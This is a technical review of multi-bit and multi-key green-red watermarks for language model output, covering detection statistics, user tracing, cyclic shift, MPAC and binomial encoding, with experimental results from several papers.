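# Multi-bit and multi-key extensions of green-red watermarks for language models

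## How a green-red watermark works, and why add messages or keys

A green-red watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's output. As the model writes, the watermarking software makes it more likely to choose words from a secret "green" part of the vocabulary, which changes at each step. The text looks ordinary to readers, but someone with the secret key can work out which words were green at each step and count more of them than chance would produce. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, January 2023) proposed the scheme, and much of the later research on text watermarks builds on it.

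In its original form, the watermark lets a detector check only whether a text is marked, so researchers call it a zero-bit watermark. Multi-bit extensions also embed a message, such as the number of the account that requested the text. Multi-key extensions switch among several secret keys, which makes the mark harder for outsiders to copy.

### Tilting the choice of the next token

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by giving token k, with score l_k, the probability exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over all tokens i. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and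 repeats the process.

A watermark can use a secret rule to influence that random draw. When several words would fit about equally well, the choice among them makes little difference to a reader, so the rule can favor some over others. It has no such freedom when only one continuation makes sense. Entropy is the usual measure of how much choice the model has at a given step.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a "hard" rule that forbids the model to use any token outside the green list. It is very easy to detect, but it wrecks predictable text: if "Obama" happens to be red after "Barack", the model cannot write the name. Their "soft" rule, the one that later work adopted, only raises the scores of green tokens. At every step the software does the following:

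1. It takes the last h tokens and feeds them, with the secret key, into a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input.
2. It uses that number to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list holding a share γ of the tokens and a red list holding the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
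4. It applies softmax to the altered scores and draws the next token as usual.

The number h is the context width, γ is the green share and δ is the bias. Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight in the draw by exp(δ), which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. Suppose the model gives "big" and "large" a probability of one half each, and only "big" is green. With δ = 2, the probability of "big" rises to 0.88. If the model instead gives "Obama" a probability of 0.99, and "Obama" is red while every alternative is green, its probability falls only to 0.93. The soft rule therefore changes probabilities much more when several tokens are likely than when one dominates.

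### Counting the green tokens

Detection does not need the model. The detector goes through the text, hashes each group of h tokens with the key, rebuilds the green list for the position that follows, and checks whether the token there is on it. In a text that someone wrote without knowledge of the key, each token has a chance γ of being green. Among T tokens the detector should then find about γT green ones, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1−γ)T). If it actually finds s, the z-score expresses the surplus in standard deviations:

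z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

When the green share is 0.25, an unmarked text of 100 tokens contains 25 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 4.33. If the detector counts 40, then z = (40 − 25)/4.33 = 3.46. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least this high. Under a normal distribution, it is about 0.00027, or roughly one text in 3,700.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues would not flag this text, because they usually require z > 4, which takes at least 43 green tokens out of 100. Under the normal distribution, that threshold gives a false positive rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. A 200-token text with the same 40% of green tokens would be flagged, with z = 4.9, because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the length and the standard deviation only with its square root.

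They tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, using passages of about 200 tokens that continued news-like web text. With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of z > 4, the detector caught 99.4% of the watermarked passages at δ = 2 and 72.9% at δ = 1. A larger bias strengthens the mark but lowers the quality of the text, because the model more often picks words to which it would otherwise give low probability. Most of the missed passages were low-entropy, typically text that the model had memorised and reproduced nearly word for word. One such passage had a z-score of −1.13, below the zero expected by chance, while passages where the model had more plausible words to choose from scored around 12.

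These trials produced practically no false positives, but each involved only about 500 texts, too few to check a rate of three in 100,000. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, later ran the check on a much larger scale and found that when the false-positive rate predicted from the z-score is low, the actual rate is higher.

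### How many preceding tokens to hash

A larger context width h makes the green lists harder for an outsider to learn, but it also makes the watermark less likely to survive editing.

Each token helps determine the green lists for the next h tokens. If an editor replaces one token, the new one may be red, and the next h lists change, so the tokens in those positions are green only by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that with h = 5 and γ = 0.5, one changed token adds an average of 2.5 red tokens further down. With h = 1, the damage is small. Even if an attacker knows every list and changes 200 tokens in a 1,000-token text that had no red tokens, the edited text has at most 400 red tokens. The remaining 600 green tokens still give z = 6.3.

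A wide context, however, hides the rule better. An outsider can collect the model's output, note what tends to follow each combination of h tokens, and pick out the words that turn up too often. At h = 1 there is one green list per vocabulary item, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues thought an attacker could discover many of these lists, at least in part, with conceivable effort. They estimated that tabulating every list would take |V|^(1+h) tokens, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens at h = 1 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ at h = 3. But an attacker doesn't need every list and can do a lot with just those for common phrases. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended h = 2 or 3 for the simple version of the scheme.

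Fernandez and colleagues detected fewer edited texts with h = 0 than with h = 1, although h = 0 should survive editing best, because its green list never changes and an edit spoils only the token it touches. They had Guanaco-7b, a chat model, answer 1,000 prompts, set the detector to a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, and then replaced each token with probability 0.3. With δ = 4 and h = 1, they detected 88% of the texts before the replacements and 58% after. With h = 0, they detected 70% before and 39% after. A likely reason is that their detector scores each combination of context and token only once, to keep repetitions from inflating the count, so at h = 0 it can score only the distinct tokens of the text. They also saw more repetition in the output at low h, sometimes enough to make the answers unusable.

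### What an attacker might want

The literature deals with three attacks. Watermark stealing means estimating the green lists from the model's outputs, without the key. Forgery, which many papers call spoofing, means getting the detector to flag text that the provider did not generate. Removal means editing or paraphrasing watermarked text until the detector no longer flags it.

Stealing matters mainly because someone who knows which words are green and which are red can add the watermark to their own text, or remove it from a watermarked text with fewer changes. Removal doesn't require stealing, though, because anyone with a second language model can have it rephrase the text.

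### Why put a message in the text

A zero-bit mark shows that one of a provider's models probably wrote a text, but not for whom or when. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) lists user identifiers, timestamps and licensing metadata among the information providers may want to embed. A provider could use a user identifier to trace a fraudulent message to an account. A timestamp would help to date a text that has circulated for a while. Fernandez and colleagues suggest recording which model version produced the text.

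These uses need messages of different lengths. A message of m bits distinguishes 2^m cases, so four bits are enough for 16 model versions, 12 bits for every day of 11 years, and 20 bits for about a million accounts. A service with a billion accounts needs 30 bits, all of which must be recovered from the same few hundred word choices that the zero-bit detector uses only to test for a watermark. The stakes also differ. A false alarm from a zero-bit detector wrongly labels text as machine-written, whereas a misread identifier links the text to a particular customer who had nothing to do with it.

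### Two uses of several keys

One way to embed a message is to give each message its own key. For example, a provider with 1,000 customers can assign each customer a different key and use it to generate all of that customer's text. To trace a text, the provider runs the detector with every key and picks the one with the highest score. That key identifies the customer, so the text needs no other change to carry the message.

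In their first paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed using several keys for a different purpose, to make the watermark harder to steal. The provider keeps a pool of interchangeable keys and draws one at random for each response, so the matching key does not identify the user. A thief who combines many responses mixes lists from different keys, and a word that is green under one may be red under another. For γ = 0.5, they recommend constructing the lists so that every word is green under exactly half of the keys. The preferences then cancel out on average, and counting word frequencies does not reveal the lists.

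Papers use the term "multiple keys" for both a pool of keys and personal keys, but personal keys don't give the protection that a pool does. A customer with a personal key gets every response under that key, and can tabulate word frequencies as easily as if the provider had only one key. Someone else who collects enough of that customer's published text might learn the customer's green lists and forge text that would be traced to that customer. A provider that wanted both tracing and protection could give each customer a small pool, but would then have more keys to test.

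Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that every extra key gives unmarked text another chance to match by luck. At z > 4, a pool of four keys raises the nominal false positive rate from about 0.003% to 0.013%, which a slightly higher threshold corrects. With 1,000 customer keys, about 3% of unmarked texts would match at least one key, so the threshold has to rise considerably further, and the detector then misses weakly marked texts. When each possible message has its own key, every added bit also doubles the time needed to test all the keys. For longer messages, researchers therefore tend to keep a single key and let the message bits determine which tokens count as green.

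### What providers have deployed

Text watermarks are now widely used, but the main deployments use sampling methods other than the green-red scheme. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) lists SynthID-Text in Google's Gemini, Anthropic's mark in Claude, OpenAI's textGrain and Meta's TextSeal. TextSeal uses two keys, but it does so to keep repeated answers varied. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that the mark in Claude, a version of SynthID-Text, carries no identifying information and cannot be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) confirms that the published SynthID-Text method embeds nothing about the user, but adds that a provider could still identify customers by giving each a separate key, and that no outside test would reveal this.

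## Three Bricks: exact p-values and one key per user

A provider that tests a text against thousands of customer keys will get some good matches by chance, so it has to know how rare a given match is. The z-score is not accurate enough for this. Fernandez and colleagues measured its error, replaced it with an exact test, and used that test to trace texts to individual users.

### A million tests on unmarked text

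Fernandez and colleagues measured the false positive rate on 100,000 Wikipedia texts in many languages, each 256 tokens long. They ran the detector on each text under ten different keys, with a green share of 0.25, which gave a million tests for each context width. None of the texts carried a watermark, so every detection was a false positive.

At a threshold of p < 10⁻⁵, a million tests should produce about ten false positives. The z-score produced far more, especially at small context widths. Three Bricks concluded that the context width h would have to be much greater than 8 for the z-score's p-values to be reliable. But a context that wide would make the watermark less likely to survive editing.

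The excess arises because the normal distribution poorly approximates the probability of very high green-token counts, and because ordinary text is repetitive, which makes the detector count some evidence many times.

### Replacing the normal approximation

If each token of an unmarked text has an independent chance γ of being green, the number of green tokens S follows a binomial distribution. The z-score relies on a normal approximation to this distribution, which is accurate near the average but less accurate in the tails and for short texts. When γ is 0.25, the binomial distribution is also skewed, so very high counts are more common than under the symmetrical normal curve.

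Fernandez and colleagues therefore compute the p-value from the binomial distribution itself. For s green tokens among T, it is

P(S ≥ s) = I_γ(s, T − s + 1)

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function. Standard statistical software can compute it directly, and it equals the sum of the binomial probabilities of s, s + 1 and so on up to T.

In the earlier example of a 100-token text with 40 green tokens, the normal approximation gave a p-value of about 0.00027. The exact test gives about 0.00069, two and a half times as high. The original paper describes the p-value as P(S > s), which leaves out the observed count and would give only 0.00032 here. The paper's beta function does include that count, and Fernandez writes the probability correctly as P(S ≥ s) in his doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025).

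### Scoring each sequence once

The exact test reduced false positives, but there were still too many because the tokens of a real text are not independent. When the same context and next token recur, the token has the same color as before, so it adds to the count without adding evidence.

One of the Wikipedia texts lists the species of *Nesothrips*, a genus of insects. Each line starts with a line break, a bullet and the genus name, which the tokenizer splits into five pieces. At h = 2, every line therefore repeats the same five combinations of context and token. If most of the five happen to be green, the detector counts them again on every line. The p-value for this text was 10⁻²¹, although it carried no watermark.

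The remedy is to skip repeats. Fernandez and colleagues tried skipping every token whose context had already occurred, and skipping a token only if the same context and token had already occurred together. They preferred the second rule because it leaves more tokens to score and so catches more watermarked texts. The second rule also works at h = 0, where there is no context to compare. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already described it but did not use it in their experiments.

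With the binomial test and this rule, the measured false positive rates matched the predicted ones at every context width except h = 0, where the measured rate was still slightly higher. The rule excludes few tokens at wider contexts. In an experiment with chat answers, the detector could score about 150 tokens per text at h = 1 or h = 4, but only about 100 at h = 0.

### Correcting for the number of keys

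Fernandez and colleagues trace a text to the user whose key gives the lowest p-value, and then correct that p-value for the number of keys, M. If an unmarked text has a chance p of scoring this well under one key, it has a chance (1 − p)^M of failing to do so under all M keys. The chance that at least one key does this well is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^M

Finding 40 green tokens out of 100 is fairly strong evidence of a watermark when there is only one key (p = 0.00069). If the provider has 1,000 keys and this is the best match among them, the corrected p-value is about 0.5. An unmarked text would match at least one key this well about half the time, so the match is not evidence of a watermark.

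The provider can compensate by requiring more green tokens. For an overall false positive rate of one in 1,000, a 100-token text needs 40 green tokens with one key, 43 with ten keys, 48 with a thousand and 54 with a million. The requirement rises slowly because the chance of reaching a given count in unwatermarked text falls quickly as the count increases.

The exact test matters more as the number of keys grows, because the thresholds move further into the tail, where the normal approximation is worst. With a million keys, a detector that used the normal approximation would treat 51 green tokens as enough to flag a text, and would therefore flag about 2% of unmarked texts, twenty times the intended rate.

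### Scoring every message in one pass

Testing M keys separately means generating M green lists for every token of the text. Fernandez and colleagues instead derive all the lists from a single secret vector, which they generate at each step from the context and one key. Each message corresponds to a different rotation of the vector, so they call the method a cyclic shift.

For a green-red watermark, the vector can be pictured as a ring of green and red positions. Suppose the ring has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and only 0 and 3 are green. Under message m, token v takes its color from position v + m, wrapping around from 7 to 0. If the next token is number 2, it is green under message 1, because 2 + 1 = 3, and under message 6, because 2 + 6 wraps around to 0. It is red under all other messages. The detector gets these results by reading the ring once, starting at position 2. It gives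 a point to messages 1 and 6, then moves on to the next token, which has a new ring. By the end of the text, it has a score for every message.

The ring needs at least as many positions as there are messages (M) and at least as many as there are tokens in the vocabulary (|V|), so its length is the larger of M and |V|. With a vocabulary of 50,000, messages of up to 15 bits require no extra length. Each further bit doubles M, so a 20-bit message needs a ring of about a million positions and a 30-bit message more than a billion. The software generates a ring this long for every token of the text, both when the model writes the text and when the detector checks it.

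*Advancing Beyond Identification* (Yoo, Ahn and Kwak, 2023) states that cyclic shift cannot carry more than about 15 bits. This limit applies to the paper's own version, which shuffles the vocabulary and rotates the shuffled list. After |V| rotations the list returns to its starting order, so any further messages would share green lists with earlier ones. The original algorithm can rotate a list longer than the vocabulary, using only the first |V| positions after each rotation. The demonstration script *LLM_watermarking / watermark.py* also sets the list's length to the vocabulary size or the number of messages, whichever is larger.

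In practice, computing time sets the limit. Yoo and colleagues also applied cyclic shift to a watermark that changes the sampling instead of using green lists. The 15-bit limit does not apply to this watermark, but lengthening the message from 16 to 24 bits raised the time to generate a text from 14 to 50 seconds. With their own scheme, which assigns each token to one part of the message, longer messages did not increase generation time.

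### Tracing simulated users

Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts with Guanaco-7b. They used a green share of 0.25, a bias of δ = 3 and a context width of h = 4. The texts ranged from 4 to 252 tokens and averaged 149. To simulate more users, they added identifiers that had no texts but that the detector could still pick by mistake.

The detector named a user only if the corrected p-value was below the chosen false positive rate. The table gives the share of watermarked texts that the detector traced to the right user.

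| Overall false positive rate | 10 users | 100 users | 1,000 users | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 84% | 77% | 73% | 68% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 69% | 64% | 59% | 55% |

Multiplying the number of users by ten reduced performance by four to seven percentage points. Tightening the false positive rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduced it by 13 to 15 points.

Three Bricks also states that the source can be identified half the time among 100,000 users, at a false positive rate of 10⁻⁶. Fernandez repeats the claim in the thesis, but the tables in both works stop at 10,000 users. The figure is plausible, because another loss of four or five points would bring 55% down to about 50%.

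At this scale, Three Bricks reports no false accusations. The detector sometimes failed to trace a watermarked text to any user, but it never traced one to the wrong user. With 100,000 keys and an overall false positive rate of 10⁻⁶, the detector attributes a text to a user only if that user's key gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹ or lower, which another user's key almost never does.

The paper has less evidence about how the strong bias used in the experiment affects text quality. Fernandez and colleagues tested watermarked Llama models on question answering, mathematics and programming, but with δ = 1. At h = 4, the average score fell from 20.5 to 19.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 32.6 to 32.1 for the 30-billion-parameter model. In their separate test on chat answers, a watermark with δ = 1 and h = 4 was so weak that the detector caught only 2% of the texts at a false positive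 rate of 10⁻⁵. For δ = 3, they report only how similar in meaning the watermarked answers were to unwatermarked ones. The similarity score was 0.60, compared with 0.62 at δ = 1.

The tracing experiment also used only unedited texts. In the test on chat answers, with the same δ = 3 and h = 4, the detector caught 76% of unedited texts at a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, but only 3% after each token was replaced with probability 0.3. That test used a single key, and tracing among many users would need an even stricter threshold.

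The wide context explains much of the loss. At h = 4, a token is certain to keep its color only if it and the four tokens before it are all left unchanged, which happens with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At h = 1, the probability is 0.7², or 49%, and detection fell from 77% to 30%. Random replacement is a harsh test because it spreads the changes throughout the text. Someone who rewrites only one paragraph may change as many words but disturb far fewer contexts.

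### Declining to name a user

A detector that always returns the best-scoring message will sometimes return the wrong one. *CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, September 2026) describes a watermark whose detector may abstain, and proves an upper bound on how often it returns a wrong message.

CertMark uses the key and the message to generate the random numbers that decide each draw, instead of using green lists. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and to someone without the key, a single text looks exactly like an ordinary sample from the model. One drawback is that the same prompt with the same key and message always produces the same text, unless the provider adds fresh randomness. The paper proposes a way to do this but does not test it.

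The software splits the message into chunks, and the context determines which chunk a token carries. To read a chunk, the detector does the following:

1. It tries every possible value of the chunk and works out the random number u, between 0 and 1, that each value would have assigned to each token in the text. Under the correct value, these numbers tend to be high, because the draw favors tokens with high numbers. Under a wrong value, they are spread evenly.
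2. It adds up −ln(1 − u) over the n tokens that carry the chunk. The score of a wrong value then follows a known distribution, the gamma distribution with shape n.
3. It takes the value with the highest score and calculates the probability that a given wrong value would score at least as high.
4. It multiplies this probability by the number of wrong values, which is 2^k − 1 for a chunk of k bits. If the result is no greater than a chosen limit α, it returns the value. Otherwise it abstains.

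The probability of returning a wrong value for the chunk is then at most α. For an 8-bit chunk and α = 0.01, the probability in step 3 must be at most 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. Dividing α by the number of chunks gives the same guarantee for the whole message.

Batorski and colleagues write that earlier multi-bit schemes return the highest-scoring message without any such limit. The difference from *Three Bricks* is smaller than this suggests. Its tracing detector also names a user only if the best match passes a threshold corrected for the number of keys, and a similar calculation would limit its false accusations. Fernandez and colleagues reported how many false accusations they observed but did not prove a limit.

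Batorski and colleagues checked their guarantee on 950 watermarked chunks from each of two models, in texts of 150 tokens. At α = 0.01, the detector returned a wrong value for 0.6% of the chunks from Qwen3.5-4B and 0.3% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. It often had to abstain to stay within the limit. A second version, which also needs the prompt and the model, abstained less often. The table gives the share of chunks for which each version abstained at α = 0.01.

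| Task | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with model | Llama, text only | Llama, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a text | 8% | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| Writing a story | 2% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Summarizing an article | 73% | 39% | 99% | 66% |

Summaries are hardest because the source article leaves the model little choice of words. In one case, unmarked text also passed the test too often. At α = 0.001, the text-only detector returned a message for six of 950 unmarked Qwen chunks, when about one was expected.

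Another experiment compared CertMark with cyclic shift, using 8-bit messages and texts of 150 to 300 tokens from Qwen. When the model continued a text, both schemes recovered every bit from the text alone. For summaries, cyclic shift recovered 96.3% of the bits and CertMark 98.8%. The continuations had an average perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model, of 7.5 with cyclic shift and 5.3 with CertMark. Cyclic shift's perplexity is higher because it pushes the model towards green words.

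The guarantee covers only chance errors. Batorski and colleagues warn that a stolen key or a forged message could still lead a provider to blame the wrong person, and advise against treating a watermark alone as conclusive evidence when the stakes are high.

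## Codable watermarking and MPAC: carrying longer messages

Cyclic shift has to score every possible message. This is practical for a million users, but a 32-bit message has more than four billion possible values. Two other schemes appeared at about the same time as Three Bricks. Codable watermarking still scores every message but does less damage to the text. MPAC splits the message into parts and reads each part separately, which makes longer messages possible.

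### Vanilla-Marking and Balance-Marking

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Codable Watermarking for Injecting Multi-bits Information to LLMs*, call a watermark codable if it can carry a message the provider chooses. Their simplest version, Vanilla-Marking, hashes the message with the preceding token to seed the vocabulary split, so each message has its own green list of about half the vocabulary. As with cyclic shift, the detector scores every possible message and picks the one with the most green tokens.

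A random half of the vocabulary sometimes leaves out every word that fits. Balance-Marking avoids this by using a small second model, such as GPT-2, to estimate which words are likely. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It runs the small model on the last ten tokens to get a probability for every possible next token.
2. It shuffles the vocabulary, using the message and the preceding token as the seed.
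3. It goes down the shuffled list, adding up the probabilities, and stops when the total reaches one half. The tokens up to that point form the green list.

The green list therefore always contains some likely words. Predictable tokens also don't affect which message the detector chooses. If "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 after "Barack", the green list's total probability cannot reach one half without it, so "Obama" is green under every message. The large model can write the name freely, and the token adds one point to every message's score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The detector also needs the small model, but not the large model or the prompt.

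With 20-bit messages, the detector would have to build about a million green lists for every token. Wang and colleagues reduce this to 100 by using a second hash function to map each message to a number from 1 to 100, which replaces the message in the seed. In the appendix's formula, this number depends only on the message. About 10,500 messages would then share each number and have the same green lists throughout the text, so the detector could not tell them apart. Since the experiments recovered most messages, the software presumably works differently. If the number also depends on the preceding token, two messages share a green list at only about one token in 100, and the detector can distinguish them using the other tokens.

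Wang and colleagues tested both versions with OPT-1.3B on 500 prompts from news text. The model wrote 200 tokens per prompt, with either 10 or 5 tokens per message bit. At 10 tokens per bit, a 20-bit message fills the text. At both rates, Balance-Marking recovered more messages than Vanilla-Marking at the same perplexity. The table gives the share of messages that Balance-Marking recovered with different small models. Wang and colleagues do not state which rate these figures are for.

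| Model used to estimate probabilities | Perplexity 3.2 | Perplexity 3.35 | Perplexity 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 83.1% | 91.3% | 95.3% |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 88.6% | 93.8% | 96.7% |
| OPT-1.3B itself | 91.7% | 94.8% | 96.9% |

A better estimate of the probabilities helps most when the watermark is weak. Editing reduces Balance-Marking's advantage because its green lists depend on the last ten tokens, while Vanilla-Marking's depend on only the last one. When Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens instead of 5%, the two versions performed more similarly. They did not test edited texts at 5 tokens per bit because editing made both versions ineffective at that rate.

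### MPAC: one part of the message per token

Yoo and colleagues call their scheme MPAC, short for multi-bit watermarking via position allocation. It divides the message into positions and uses each token to carry only one of them. To write a token, the software does the following:

1. It hashes the preceding token to get a seed.
2. It uses the seed to pick a position in the message, and reads the digit there.
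3. It uses the same seed to shuffle the vocabulary and split it into equal lists, or colors, one for each value the digit can take.
4. It adds the bias δ to the tokens of the color that matches the digit.

A green share of 0.25 gives four colors, so each digit carries two bits and an 8-bit message has four positions. The message 01110010, for example, splits into 01, 11, 00 and 10, or the digits 1, 3, 0 and 2. If the seed picks the second position, the software favors color 3.

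The detector works out each token's position and color and counts the token as a vote for that color at that position. At each position, the color with the most votes gives the digit. In a text of 200 tokens, each of the four positions gets about 50 votes. In unmarked text, each color would get about 12.5 of them. If the bias raises the favored color's share from 25% to 45%, that color gets 22 or 23.

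The detector fills in a table of four positions by four colors instead of scoring 256 messages. The table for a 32-bit message is still small, with 16 positions, but each position gets only 12 or 13 votes. The votes are also uneven, because each common word always maps to the same position. With four positions and a context width of 1, Yoo and colleagues found that the busiest position received 32% of the tokens and the least busy 20%.

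The MPAC experiments used LLaMA-2-7B on news text, with δ = 2 and about 250 tokens per text. The table gives the share of bits the detector read correctly, before and after half of each text was replaced with human writing, and the share of unedited texts it recognised as watermarked.

| Message length | Bits correct, unedited | Bits correct, half human text | Detected at a false positive rate of 10⁻³ | Detected at 10⁻⁵ |
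|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98.6% | 90.0% | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| 16 bits | 95.1% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| 24 bits | 89.9% | 75.5% | 94.3% | 85.1% |
| 32 bits | 87.1% | 72.3% | 91.5% | 79.3% |

The paper's main text gives slightly different detection rates at 10⁻³, of 98% for 8 bits and 91% for 32 bits. Generating 250 tokens took 8.2 seconds with either an 8-bit or a 32-bit message, and 7.9 seconds without a watermark.

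Paraphrasing did more damage. After GPT-3.5 rewrote 250-token texts carrying 8-bit messages, the detector read 73% of the bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. With 500-token texts, it read 80% correctly. After a lighter rewrite by Dipper, a paraphrasing model, it read 92% of the bits correctly in 8-bit messages and 74% in 32-bit messages.

Yoo and colleagues also let the detector return a list of candidates instead of one message. The detector starts with the most likely message and substitutes the runner-up color at the positions where the vote was least clear. With a list of 16, accuracy after the GPT-3.5 rewrite rises from 73% to 91%. But this figure counts only the candidate closest to the true message, and a provider tracing a text would not know which one that is. For 8-bit messages, the best of 16 random guesses would also have about 80% of its bits correct on average. A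 list can still be useful if the provider has other evidence, such as server logs, to check the candidates against.

### Bit accuracy and message accuracy

A detector can recover most bits correctly but few whole messages. Gilani, Vithana and colleagues (2026) point out in *ArcMark* that if each bit has an independent chance p of being wrong, a message of k bits is correct with probability (1 − p)^k. At 95% accuracy per bit, the detector would recover a whole 32-bit message only 19% of the time. In practice, errors cluster in texts where the model had little choice of words, so the true figure may be higher. Message accuracy matters more than bit accuracy for tracing users, because an identifier with one wrong bit can belong to another customer.

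Which scheme looks better also depends on whether accuracy is measured per bit or per message. Yoo and colleagues compared MPAC with Vanilla-Marking on 24-bit messages and found bit accuracies of 89.9% for MPAC and 87.6% for Vanilla-Marking. When Vanilla-Marking picks a wrong message, about half the bits are still right by chance, so its bit accuracy implies that it recovered about 75% of the messages completely. MPAC splits the message over 12 positions, each wrong about 15% of the time. If those errors are independent, all 12 positions are right in only about 14% of texts. These message accuracies are estimates that do not appear in the paper. The comparison used only 100 texts for Vanilla-Marking, but the gap is large.

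Gloaguen and colleagues measured the same effect directly, using 16-bit messages and watermarks that leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Cyclic shift recovered 88.9% of the bits and 77.8% of whole messages correctly. BiMark, a descendant of MPAC, recovered 84.8% of the bits but only 11.4% of whole messages.

Error-correcting codes can repair some decoding errors. Qu and colleagues' scheme RSBH, for example, expands a 32-bit message from four blocks to six so that the detector can correct one wrong block. With more blocks, however, each one gets fewer tokens.

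### Why MPAC's detector overrates human text

MPAC can also test whether a text carries a watermark at all. The detector adds up the votes for the winning color at every position and computes a z-score from the total, as if the message were known in advance. But it chose the winning colors from the same votes, and even in human text one color always comes out ahead by chance, which inflates the z-score.

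In the example with 50 votes at each of four positions, unmarked text gives each color 12.5 votes on average, but the largest of the four gets about 16. The detector therefore counts about 65 tokens where it expects 50, which gives an average z-score of about 2.4. For a 32-bit message, with 16 positions, the average is about 4.8, so a typical human text would exceed the usual threshold of 4. (These figures come from a normal approximation and are not in the paper.)

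This error does not affect the detection rates in the table above, because Yoo and colleagues set the false positive rate using about 100,000 unmarked texts rather than the z-score. But it helps explain why detection gets worse as messages get longer. Extra positions raise the scores of unmarked texts more than those of watermarked texts, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Yoo and colleagues tried several other test statistics, but none worked better.

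Gloaguen and colleagues confirmed on 1,000 human-written texts that MPAC's p-values produce too many false positives. They corrected the p-values by simulating the scores that unmarked text would get. This makes the false positive rate accurate but does not restore the ability to distinguish watermarked text from unmarked text.

### Binomial encoding: every bit in every token

In MPAC, each token provides evidence only about the message position assigned to it. Gloaguen and colleagues' binomial encoding instead makes every token carry evidence about every bit. At each step, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a string of random bits as long as the message. A token's score is the number of its bits that match the message, and the method favors tokens with high scores. The method is named for the binomial distribution that the scores follow.

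Suppose the message is 010 and three words would fit. If "large" has the string 010, it matches all three bits and scores 3. If "big" has 011, it scores 2, and if "huge" has 101, it scores 0, so the software favors "large" most. The detector doesn't have the message, so it looks up the string of each word in the text and counts each bit as one vote for the message bit in the same position. "Large" adds one vote for 0 in the first position, 1 in the second and 0 in the third.

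If every token encodes every bit, a 200-token text gives 200 votes on each bit. Each vote is weaker than in MPAC, because a suitable word will almost never match all the bits of a 32-bit message. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that encoding every bit in every token can always do at least as well as assigning tokens to positions in the message. In their tests with 32-bit messages, splitting the message into segments made the results worse.

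They also developed an encoder that tracks the votes while the model writes. For each bit, it estimates the chance that the majority will be correct at the end if the remaining text adds only random votes. It then favors the words that improve these chances the most, so a tied bit gets more help than one that is already 30 votes ahead. This recovers more whole messages, but it leaves many bits with narrow majorities that are harder to distinguish from chance.

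### Testing without assuming a watermark

Most earlier tests measured accuracy only on texts known to contain a message. Gloaguen and colleagues object that a provider does not know whether a text it finds online contains one, and that the decoders return a message for any text, even if a person wrote it. Yoo and colleagues did test detection, but separately from decoding.

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to use some of the bits as a checksum that the detector can verify. With k check bits, a random message passes with a probability of about 2^−k, but those k bits can't carry other information. The second is to calculate a p-value for each bit and count the bit as recovered only if it is correct and its p-value is below 0.01. Because this threshold applies to each bit separately, about 27% of unmarked texts would have at least one passing bit when the message has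 32 bits. A provider would therefore still need to correct for the number of bits, much as Three Bricks corrects for the number of keys.

### How MPAC compares with newer schemes

In May 2026, Gloaguen and colleagues compared binomial encoding with eight earlier schemes, including cyclic shift, MPAC, RSBH and ArcMark. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,000 questions in 250 to 350 tokens each. The best scheme depended on the length of the message:

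- **16 bits:** Cyclic shift recovered the most whole messages for a given text quality.
- **32 bits:** Binomial encoding with vote tracking did best when the watermark had to stay weak. In one test with a perplexity limit of 4, it recovered 40.4% of the messages, compared with 4.8% for RSBH, the best of the earlier schemes. RSBH and MPAC caught up when the watermark was stronger.
- **64 bits:** Binomial encoding with vote tracking again did best. Cyclic shift and ArcMark could not take part in the tests at 32 or 64 bits, because their decoders try every message.

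MPAC is no longer the most accurate scheme for long messages, but it is still accurate for short ones and relatively fast. With 8-bit messages and a perplexity limit of 8, MPAC, cyclic shift and binomial encoding each recovered more than 99% of the messages. With 32-bit messages, a perplexity limit of 6 and 20% of the words deleted, binomial encoding without vote tracking read 79.4% of the bits correctly, while MPAC read 72.4%, the most of any earlier scheme. MPAC generated text almost four times as fast as the main version of binomial encoding, although a simplified version came close to MPAC's speed.

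The comparison may slightly understate MPAC's accuracy, because Gloaguen and colleagues ran it with two colors and a green share of 0.5. In Yoo and colleagues' own tests, four colors and a green share of 0.25 raised bit accuracy for 32-bit messages from 84.9% to 87.1%.

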